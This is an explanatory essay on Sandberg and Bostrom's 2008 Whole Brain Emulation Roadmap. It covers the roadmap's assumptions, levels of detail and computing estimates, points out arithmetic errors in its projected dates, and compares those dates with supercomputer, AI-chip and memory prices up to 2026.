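# Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and its feasibility dates

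## What the 2008 report proposed and what it assumed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that behaves in essentially the same way. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a 130-page technical report on what such a copy would require and how soon the computers for it might become affordable.

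The brain signals through neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends out brief electrical pulses along a projection called the axon. Neurons meet at synapses, where one cell usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The pulses depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open in about a tenth of a millisecond to let charged atoms through. The report's working figures for a human brain are 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections. Long-term memory depends on changes in the strength of synapses, and perhaps in which cells they join, so copying a particular person would require a scan of that person's brain.

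### From the Oxford workshop to a "first draft"

Sandberg and Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty. The institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007) page, the invited experts came from fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The thirteen participants included Ralph Merkle, who had written a technical report on the same problem in 1989, and Robin Hanson, who had written about the economics of copyable minds in 1994. The participants left ethics, personal identity and social consequences for another occasion. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined a white paper circulated among the participants with the participants' suggested additions. IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from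 FHI* (2008) announced the resulting report on 29 October 2008.

Sandberg and Bostrom call the roadmap "only" a first draft, for others to correct as better information arrives. (Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has since described a group working on a revised version.) They answer the objection that the study was premature by arguing that the stakes may be extremely high, that weak methods are the best anyone has, and that the alternative is to ignore something that could prove pivotal. That is a fair argument for doing the study, but it doesn't make the resulting numbers more reliable.

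To discipline their speculation, Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed an idea from Nick Szabo's *Falsifiable design* (2007), an essay on how to judge machines that nobody can yet build. Szabo starts from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe a device well enough for another engineer to make it. Futuristic proposals cannot meet that standard, so Szabo asks only for a description good enough to start a research project whose experiments would either lead towards a working device or show that the design probably cannot work. The designer must also list every assumption that no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Szabo argues that a proposal without such a list should carry no weight in any important decision.

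Szabo also notes that mathematical proof is enough in computer science and that scaling up a known process is fairly safe, but that chemistry and biology are full of surprises. Brain emulation involves both kinds of field, since it depends on forecasts about computers and on neuroscience.

### Emulation and simulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one computer run another's software. Sandberg and Bostrom use this as their model for brain emulation. The emulator reproduces the bits stored in the original machine's memory and the processor's operations on them. It leaves out the circuit voltages, because modelling them would slow the program down and add little. The right amount of detail depends on the purpose. An emulator can skip many of the original machine's internal steps if only the result of a calculation is needed, but a programmer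 may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

In their usage a simulation has some of the relevant properties of a system and an emulation has all of them. A footnote gives a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes with its input I according to a rule f, and which produces an output through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

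A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same input. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a program that works quite differently inside but gives the right outputs because G was chosen to produce them.

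Brains probably fail the strict definition of emulation because they are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original would grow until the two behaved differently. Even three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then does something the original might have done. This standard seems reasonable, but it makes the copy harder to check, since nobody can expect it to match the original moment by moment.

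The definition also does not specify which properties are relevant. Most of the later argument is about this question, and each of the report's eleven levels of detail is a possible answer.

### Scanning, translating and running

An emulation needs three capabilities, the first of which is scanning. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destructive scanning because it is technically the simplest kind. Technicians preserve a brain after death, by chemical fixation or freezing, then cut it into pieces and image them. A dead brain holds still and tolerates stains and beams that would injure a living one. The scan records the brain's structure but not the activity that was under way, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose its memory of the time just before the scan. They doubt that it would lose more, since people have recovered after cold-water near-drownings in which their brain activity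 temporarily stopped.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to align the images, trace each neuron through them, find the synapses, identify cell types and estimate the model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. Neuroscientists have to supply the equations that describe how each kind of component behaves.

Running the model requires memory, processing speed and fast links between processors. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment for that body to act in.

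These capabilities have different sources of support. Mass markets fund faster computers regardless of any interest in brains, while microscopy and neuron modelling depend on research funding. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a cell's function from its image, have little support outside emulation itself, and the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap identifies these as the hardest to forecast. Trends are therefore easiest to project for computing, the part of the project that least needs dedicated support.

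Which capability arrives last also matters. If it is computing power, emulations of increasingly complex animals should appear before human ones, giving society some warning. If it is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron models, computers will already be powerful enough for human emulation, and the step from simple animals to humans could be sudden.

### What would count as success

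Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria, whose numbers are separate from those of the eleven levels of detail.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a given size in the brain, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list, object by object |
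| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
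| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity | Being a continuation of the original person |

The first three entries are milestones that involve no emulation. The fifth criterion requires the model's activity to be more like that of the original brain than that of any other. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation still responds as trained.

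Sandberg and Bostrom include the sixth group for completeness but set it aside because they consider its criteria poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. It is also unclear whether an emulation that met criteria 4 and 5 would meet those in the sixth group. They think the criteria up to 6a require no strong metaphysical assumptions, but 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. The report does not conclude whether the copy would be the same person, which matters to readers who hope to survive death through emulation.

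### The assumptions and what would refute them

The proposal rests on six technical assumptions.

The roadmap assumes that an ordinary computer can compute what the brain does, or that any parts it cannot compute make no difference to behaviour. A clear example of a mental ability beyond any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would refute this. If emulations kept failing for no other discoverable reason, that would be weaker evidence against it. Sandberg and Bostrom answer the common worry that brains are analogue and computers digital by arguing that digital values can approximate analogue ones to any precision. Each extra bit improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels, so the error soon falls below the noise of real synapses.

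The builders must also be able to emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They need to know its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. The large-scale behaviour should then follow, even if nobody can explain it. A model that got every part and rule right but still did not act like a brain would refute this assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary, because someone has to decide which data to collect and recognise when a model has gone wrong.

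Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation the key assumption. It holds that events below some size can be summarised without changing what happens above it. Their example of a system with this property is the laser, which may contain some 10^23 atoms, all interacting with the light. Around the point where laser action begins, the light changes far more slowly than the atoms do, so the atoms follow it almost at once. Physicists can then drop the atoms from the equations and solve for the light alone. Turbulent fluid lacks this property because large eddies break up into ever smaller ones, and all sizes are present together with no gap between them. Engineers get useful results by replacing the smallest eddies with a rough model, but this approximates the flow without reproducing its inner workings.

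A brain model might be able to leave out detail below the synapse, if a simple rule for signal strength can replace the chemistry, or only detail below chemical concentrations, if those can replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is some evidence against models coarser than the neuron, but not against models that simulate each neuron. They propose modeling the same small piece of brain at several levels of detail to see where the results stop matching the real tissue.

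According to Sandberg and Bostrom, proof that no such cut exists would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this by experiment, because a failure at one level always leaves a finer level to try, and they count the atomic scale as a likely last resort. So by Szabo's standard this assumption can fail only together with another one, that a practically realisable computer can run the model at whatever level turns out to be necessary. The extreme case is the theory that the brain computes with quantum states in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If all the microtubules formed a single quantum system, no ordinary computer could emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence for this and rate it very unlikely.

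Scientists must also be able to understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them accurately. A type of synapse or channel whose behaviour no model could predict would refute this assumption, if that behaviour mattered to the whole. The report seems to understate the difficulty here. It counts more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons signal, and predicts that more will be found. Its summary table classes the unknown ones as a "minor" implementation problem, yet the text calls building quantitative models of such chemicals' effects a sizeable challenge.

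Finally, the Roadmap assumes that accurate behaviour depends on the brain and only some parts of the body. Evidence that an emulation needed most of the body in full detail would refute this. The spinal cord is a partial exception, because it learns. An emulation given a generic cord might spend subjective months effectively paralysed while it adapted. Scanning the original cord too would avoid this with little extra work, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

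### What "earliest year" means

For most levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how many items a model must track, how much memory each item needs and how many operations per second the computer must perform. They then extend past trends in computing to find the "earliest year" when $1 million buys that much memory or speed. This assumes that Moore's law, here the steady exponential growth of computing power per dollar, continues unchanged.

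If the estimates are right, an emulation at that level, running at the speed of a living brain and at that price, cannot come sooner. A project with more money, or one that ran its emulation more slowly, could succeed earlier. But affordable hardware is only a necessary condition. The calculation does not cover whether anyone will be able to scan a whole brain by then, or will know the equations for its synapses. The 2019 date for storing a network of simple pulse-sending neurons, for instance, is a forecast about the price of memory, and it could come true without anybody having a scanned brain to store. The roadmap's wording blurs this a little by describing the year as the date at which an emulation "will be possible" for a given sum.

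## The eleven levels of detail and the computing each would need

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their list of levels from one that John Fiala presented at the Oxford workshop. Levels with larger numbers are more detailed, although the Roadmap calls them "lower".

Level 1 reproduces what the brain computes without copying its parts, much as early artificial intelligence programs tried to. Level 2 treats each brain region as a module and connects the regions in the pattern typical of the species. Level 3 models groups of neurons and their connections, using their average activity over time. Level 4 is a spiking neural network, in which each neuron is a simple unit that sends pulses to others through synapses of changing strength.

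Level 5 is a compartment model, which divides each neuron into many small electrical segments and computes the voltage in each from its ion channels and currents. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry. Level 7 adds proteins and gene activity, level 8 adds how proteins join into complexes, and level 9 adds where those complexes are in the cell. Level 10 models individual molecules, and level 11 models the quantum interactions within and between them.

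Models at the coarse end of the list need little computing, but their builders must understand what each brain area does. Models at the fine end rely on better-understood physics but need enormous amounts of simple data, such as the type and position of every molecule. At level 11, the main obstacle may be scanning, because quantum mechanics limits what anyone can measure.

### How the memory and computing figures work

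Sandberg and Bostrom estimate memory by multiplying the number of items in the model by the bytes each one needs. They estimate computing by multiplying the number of items by the operations each needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. The result is the speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), needed to run the emulation as fast as a living brain. They call the estimates "quite debatable" and aim only for the right power of ten.

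| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | 10^8 populations, 10^13 connections | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments × 10 variables | 10,000 | 10^22 |
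| 6. Metabolites | 10^16 compartments × 100 metabolites | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins × 10 states | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Location of complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites × 100 states or locations | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

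At level 4, each of the 10^15 connections needs four bytes to record where it leads and four for its current state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for 10^11 neurons, but a fifth byte would raise the total only to 9,000 terabytes. Each connection needs 10 operations per step and the model takes 1,000 steps per second, so it requires 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOPS. The Roadmap gives 10^18, which is ten times too low on its own figures.

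Level 5 assumes about 10^4 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse, for a total of 10^15. At ten one-byte variables per compartment, they take up 10^16 bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. That is barely more than level 4 needs, partly because the estimate leaves out the list of neighbours that each compartment also needs.

The computing estimate for level 5 uses 10^4 steps per second, because ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond. With 10^15 compartments and 10^3 operations per compartment per step, the emulation would need 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4, or 10^22 FLOPS. This matches the printed figure only if the 10^3 operations cover a whole compartment, since applying them to each of the 10^16 variables would give 10^23 FLOPS.

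The units are also doubtful. The report labels the 10^3 operations "per ms", and a second has only 10^3 milliseconds, so a literal reading gives 10^21 FLOPS. The 10^3 seems to come from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a pulse, which take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. An appendix to the report counts the 1,200 operations per second instead of per millisecond, and so gets 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS for a similar model, which is a thousand times too low. A fair estimate for level 5 is between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOPS.

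### Which level the workshop expected

Sandberg and Bostrom report an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6 in an informal poll at the workshop. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, though an emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once its builders understood the basics. Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4, and capturing everything its ion channels and internal chemistry compute would probably require level 6 or finer.

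The poll records the 2007 guesses of about thirteen specialists, which leave a very wide range of computing requirements. By the printed figures, level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. Some of that gap comes from how the operations are counted. The estimate for level 5 uses 10^3 operations for each compartment, while the estimate for level 6 uses 10^3 for each of the 100 metabolites in each compartment and also assumes ten times as many compartments. A method that used less computing to update the chemistry, which mostly changes more slowly than voltage, would narrow the gap considerably.

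### Complications outside the main estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom also list features of the brain that a model might have to include. They informally rate how likely an emulation is to need each feature and how hard it would be to include.

| Likelihood of being needed | Feature and the difficulty of including it |
|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term changes in synapses, undiscovered signalling chemicals, undiscovered ion channels (all minor) |
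| Likely | Spinal cord (minor) |
| Somewhat likely | Volume transmission, the body's chemical environment, growth of new neurons and connections (all medium) |
| Possible | Glia (minor), ephaptic effects (medium) |
| Very unlikely | Brain activity at the time of the scan, quantum computation, analogue computation (all profound), true randomness (medium to profound) |

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though they were long thought only to support them. Modelling glia in as much detail as neurons would increase the storage needed at least tenfold. The computing needed would rise less, because glial signals are slow, lasting seconds.

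In volume transmission, chemicals spread through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a single synapse. In one simulation, dopamine from a single release could be detected 20 micrometres away. To include this, an emulation would need a model of diffusion and a fine map of the spaces between cells. Ephaptic effects occur when the electric current from one neuron changes how easily its neighbours fire. Tracking the electric fields involved would take only about 10 terabytes of memory, but as much computing as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell.

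If the brain relied on quantum computation, none of the scanning methods the Roadmap considers would work. As evidence against this, Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in the brain last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural signals.

Nothing in the table is both likely and seriously difficult. This convenient result depends on ratings for which the report gives no numerical probabilities.

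### Richard Jones's case for molecules

The physicist Richard Jones thinks levels 4 and 5 are far too coarse. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, he compares the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, but engineers can predict what each will do without modelling the atoms, because they designed the circuits to behave the same way despite small variations. Software can therefore copy a processor's logic and ignore its physics. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect its logic to be cleanly separable from its physics. The brain's activity also keeps changing its structure, for instance when signals strengthen a synapse.

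Jones then notes that ion channels, synapses and learning all involve proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings. Such a protein can work as a logic gate, a device that gives an output only for certain inputs. It may, for example, produce one chemical only when another is present, and that product can switch other proteins on or off. Jones concludes that the molecule is the brain's basic unit of information processing, and that a true simulation would have to work at that scale, which is beyond any computing power now foreseeable. This points to level 10 of the roadmap, which would need 10^43 FLOPS.

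The best reply came in a reader's comment on the shorter version of Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*. The reader pointed out that fluids are also made of molecules, yet engineers predict their flow without tracking individual ones. The reader also argued that human DNA is too small to specify different inner workings for each of 10^11 neurons, so millions of neurons must share much the same average chemistry and be distinguished by their connections and the strengths of those connections. Jones answered that signalling molecules act individually as gates, so it isn't obvious that a law about averages would describe them.

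A model may not need to track every molecule. Levels 7 to 9 already include the amounts, states and locations of proteins. Single molecules should matter most where there are very few of them, as in the tiny spines on dendrites where many synapses sit. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that chance events among a few molecules can affect synapses and genes, but suggest that a model may need only the statistics of these events. Only experiments can show whether that is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom also note that some 200 chemicals take part in changing synaptic strength, but that many of them may do the same few basic jobs.

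Robin Hanson, who attended the workshop, gave a weaker answer in the Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" are emulated people). He wrote that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in evolved brains, and that their judgement deserves more trust than Jones's general scepticism. Jones complained that this was an argument from authority.

### Corry Shores on noise and analogue computation

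In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores offers an "argument for noise" against Sandberg and Bostrom's point that digital rounding errors soon fall below the brain's own noise. Shores cites research by A. F. Murray in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn better than digital noise did, because being wrong led them to try new connection strengths. An emulation might therefore need noise that varies continuously. But Shores's explanation would apply equally to digital noise if its steps were too small for a synapse to register.

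Shores also argues that the brain's noise may be "wild", a term from mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. In wild randomness, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and each one affects later events at unpredictable intervals. Shores doubts that a computer could easily imitate this. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a random-number program that takes a very long time to repeat itself or, if that is inadequate, a device that draws random numbers from quantum events. Neither produces wild noise by itself, but software can shape their output into noise with long-lasting correlations. Mandelbrot's definition also includes infinite variance, which cannot literally apply to a neuron because its voltage has physical limits.

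Shores adds that even a perfect copy would diverge from the original as random events accumulated, and might become a different person. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard for an emulation allows for this divergence.

### How much detail recent models need

Recent research gives some support to simple models of neurons. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) describes most cells in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, as point neurons, each with a single activity variable and no compartments. This model accounts for most phenomena of interest, even though real retinal cells process signals separately in different branches. For example, an asymmetric circuit of point neurons is enough to explain how some cells respond only to movement in one direction.

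*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) makes a similar but broader case. It describes models with no dendrites, ion channels, glia or precisely timed pulses that still give a useful account of what single neurons do, though it says this is unlikely to be true everywhere. Both works are about explaining brain functions, which is easier than reproducing one person's brain with its memories. Their results make level 4 more plausible as a starting point, but they don't show that it would be enough to emulate an individual.

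Extra detail doesn't guarantee success either. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) cites a biophysically detailed model of the entire cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that reproduces activity patterns seen in several kinds of experiment but cannot perform any meaningful behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers will still need simplified descriptions as spiking models grow, because simulating every pulse still takes so much computing.

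### Computing estimates from 2025

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the hardware requirements are "radically uncertain" because the necessary level of detail is still unknown. They work out two examples. The first, a simple form of level 4, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose charge and fire at a threshold. The second gives each neuron five compartments governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use.

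Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, they find that emulating a human brain would need a very large computing cluster, but one no more powerful than the top systems of 2025. They compare it with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 processors could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOPS at that precision.

This looks much more encouraging than the 10^22 FLOPS of level 5, but mainly because Zanichelli and colleagues assume five compartments per neuron instead of the roadmap's roughly 10,000. They cite the view that two to five are enough in many situations, but acknowledge that a highly detailed model could need hundreds or more. Both examples also leave out glia, neuromodulators and long-term changes in synapses. Such an emulation could not form new memories, so it would fail the roadmap's test of species-typical learning.

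A larger reduction could come from better programming. The roadmap assumes that the computer updates every connection at every time step, but an event-driven program updates a connection only when a pulse arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, level 4 needs about 10^16 FLOPS instead of 10^19, plus roughly 10^15 to update the neurons themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a reduction of a few orders of magnitude, but warn that it shrinks in dense, busy networks, where tracking the pulses takes a lot of computing.

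They repeat one of the roadmap's mistakes when they give the upper end of its storage estimates as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. That figure is for 10^15 compartments of 14 bytes each, which is only about 10^17 bits.

Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the links between processors limit emulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does. By one of their estimates, a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOPS and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics processor of 2025 could calculate that fast but had only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split across several processors, which must exchange pulses quickly enough to keep up.

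## How computing trends became dates, and how those dates have fared

Sandberg and Bostrom express each of the computing trends behind their dates as a "decade time", the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. Most of the data came from John McCallum's historical price lists for processors, memory and disks, which they adjusted to 2007 dollars.

The Roadmap gives 4.8 years as the time for memory per dollar to grow tenfold. For processing, it gives three such figures: 6.4 years for commodity computers, 3.9 years for supercomputer speed, and 3.7 years for supercomputer speed per dollar.

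Instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, but floating-point speed rose more slowly, roughly as instruction speed to the power 0.88. Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives the commodity figure of 6.4 years per tenfold increase. A direct fit to floating-point speed per dollar gave 7.7 years, but the data were noisier, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not use that figure for their dates.

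The 3.7-year figure rests on much less evidence. It comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which records speeds but not prices. Sandberg and Bostrom took the price of a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which cost about $100 million and ran at 1.026 petaflops (10^15 FLOPS) in 2008. They assumed that speed per dollar would grow as fast as speed. But supercomputers were getting faster partly because each new one had more processors, as they point out, and extra processors cost money.

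### The projected years

The table gives the earliest years for a budget of $1 million. The last column is a recalculation from the roadmap's formula, explained below.

| Level | Memory | Speed, commodity estimate | Speed, supercomputer estimate as printed | Supercomputer estimate recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 2008 or earlier | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
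| 5. Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolites | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7. Proteins | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9. Location of complexes | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10. Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

A $1 billion project could buy a thousand times as much computing capacity as a $1 million project, so it could reach a given capacity three "decade times" earlier, a decade time being how long a trend takes to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore subtract 14.4 years from the memory dates, 19.1 from the commodity computer dates and 11.1 from the supercomputer dates.

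Sandberg and Bostrom handle animal brains the same way, assuming that the computing needed is proportional to the number of synapses. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a mouse emulation comes 19 years earlier than a human one on the commodity estimate and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer estimate. The corresponding figures are 16 and 9.6 years for a rat, 9.7 and 5.6 for a cat, and 5.4 and 3.2 for a macaque.

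Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 51 and 30 years for the honey bee, which looks like a mistake. A bee has about 950,000 neurons, roughly 100,000 times fewer than a human, and that ratio corresponds to only 32 and 19 years. The printed deductions require a ratio of about 10^8, which is the result of dividing 10^14 human synapses by the number of *neurons* in a bee.

The single years in the table are also very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom give a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the 5.6-year trend behind the commodity estimate. Across that range, the level 4 commodity date falls between 2029 and 2062, and the level 5 date between 2045 and 2102.

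### An error in the supercomputer column

Level 4 needs 10^18 FLOPS. For $1 million, that means 10^12 FLOPS per dollar, or 10^6 MFLOPS (millions of FLOPS) per dollar. The commodity formula, with t as the year, is:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

For the result to reach 10^6, the power of ten must equal about 429,000, so its exponent must be 5.63. Then t is 2007 + 5.63 × 5.6/0.88, or late 2042, which agrees with the table.

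The supercomputer formula is:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

Here the exponent must be 4.99, and 4.99 × 3.7 is 18.5 years. The answer is 2026, but the printed date is 2019.

The printed date of 2019 follows if one ignores price. Roadrunner ran at 1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS, so level 4 needs a machine 975 times faster. At 3.7 years per tenfold gain, that takes 11 years from 2008. The same calculation gives every other date in the column to the year. The column therefore shows when a machine costing about $100 million, like Roadrunner, would be fast enough. Bringing the price down to $1 million takes two more periods of 3.7 years, so all the dates are about seven years too early.

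As a result, the $1 billion deduction gives the wrong date. Subtracting 11.1 years from the printed date for level 5 gives 2022, but the formula gives 2030.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible "before mid-century", with simple mammals one or two decades sooner. The supercomputer estimate still supports this after the correction, which moves the level 5 date from 2033 to 2041. The level 6 date moves from 2044 to 2052, past mid-century. The commodity estimate never supported the conclusion for a $1 million project, and supports it only for a $1 billion project, with a date of 2049.

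### Supercomputers since 2008

The printed column did fairly well at first as a forecast for the fastest machines. Its date for 10^18 FLOPS, or one exaflop, was 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach that speed, in 2022, but it cost about $600 million, six times as much as Roadrunner. China may have reached an exaflop earlier, since it had several machines of this class that it did not submit to the list, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

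Supercomputer performance has since fallen well behind the trend. The fastest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list is China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops, and only four others exceed one exaflop (TOP500, 2026). At the 2008 growth rate, the fastest machine would have reached about 75 exaflops by June 2026, when LineShine first appeared. Over those 18 years, performance took an average of 5.4 years to grow tenfold.

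Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed even more. Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a formula for the 500th machine, because they thought a major research project could expect to get a similar one for around $10 million. (They label the result in FLOPS, but it makes sense only in MFLOPS.) The formula predicts nearly 600 petaflops for late 2026. 翁 (2026) reports an actual figure of 2.857 petaflops in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, so the forecast was about 200 times too high. 翁 attributes the slowdown partly to new hardware now going mostly into commercial AI clusters that never appear on the list.

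Speed per dollar matters more for the roadmap's dates. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, runs at 1.809 exaflops and cost about $600 million, or roughly 3,000 MFLOPS per dollar. For late 2024, when El Capitan entered the list, the supercomputer formula predicts about 380,000 MFLOPS per dollar and the commodity formula about 1,500. From Roadrunner to El Capitan, speed per dollar grew tenfold about every 6.6 years, almost exactly the commodity rate. Two prices are limited evidence, but the forecasts are so far apart that even a large error in either price would not make the supercomputer forecast fit.

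The only commodity date that has passed is 2023, for level 3, which requires 1,000 MFLOPS per dollar. Frontier already delivered about 1,800 in 2022.

### Cheap chips and low precision

All the TOP500 speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits. AI programs can use 16 or even 8, and chips built for them do far more operations per second at those precisions. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already cost as little as $0.20 per gigaflop (10^9 FLOPS). They wrote that emulation software might gain several orders of magnitude if it could run on such chips.

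Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. The number of bit-operations is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so at 8 bits this is about 1.75 × 10^11 operations per second per dollar. The table compares this figure with those for higher precisions.

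| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second per dollar | Cost of level 4's 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, whole machine | 64-bit | 3 × 10^9 | $330 million |
| Nvidia H200 chip at $26,000 | 32-bit | 2.6 × 10^9 | $390 million |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^11 | $6 million |
| Google TPU v6e, the best value | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^11 | $2 million |

The footnote was right about the size of the gain, but most of it came from lower precision. At 32 bits, an H200 costs about $0.39 per gigaflop, nearly twice the disputed 2008 price of a consumer chip, partly because data-centre chips have large profit margins. The single-chip figures also understate the cost of computing, because they use theoretical peak speeds and leave out the rest of the computer. The Google figure is what Google pays its suppliers, not a market price.

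An emulation may not be able to use 8-bit arithmetic. A level 5 model updates each voltage 10,000 times a second, so most of the changes are tiny, and many would round to zero in a format with only 256 possible values. 8-bit arithmetic is more likely to work for a spiking network. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16 bits in their 2025 estimates, which would double the 8-bit costs in the table.

Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, a decade time of about 5.8 years. That is a little faster than the commodity trend and much slower than a decade time of 3.7 years. The record is short and the growth was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's older figures for graphics chips give decade times of 7.6 to 9.8 years.

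If growth of 49% a year continues, $1 million will buy the speed needed for level 4 at 8-bit precision in about 2030, and for level 5 in about 2053. A $1 billion project would reach level 5 around 2036. At 64-bit precision, extending the trend from Roadrunner through El Capitan gives 2068 for level 5 at $1 million, the same as the Roadmap's commodity date, and 2048 at $1 billion. "Before mid-century" therefore still looks reasonable for processors if the buyer is a very large project.

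### Memory, the forecast that failed

Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be the easier requirement. Level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes, so the 2019 date implies a price of about $0.12 per gigabyte.

Memory has never come close to that price. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that a 64-gigabyte kit of ordinary PC memory cost $240 in September 2025, or $3.75 per gigabyte. That was 30 times the implied price, six years after the projected date. A year later the same kit cost $1,300 to $1,400, or more than $20 per gigabyte. At that price the memory for level 4 would cost about $170 million. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would reduce these gaps by roughly a third.

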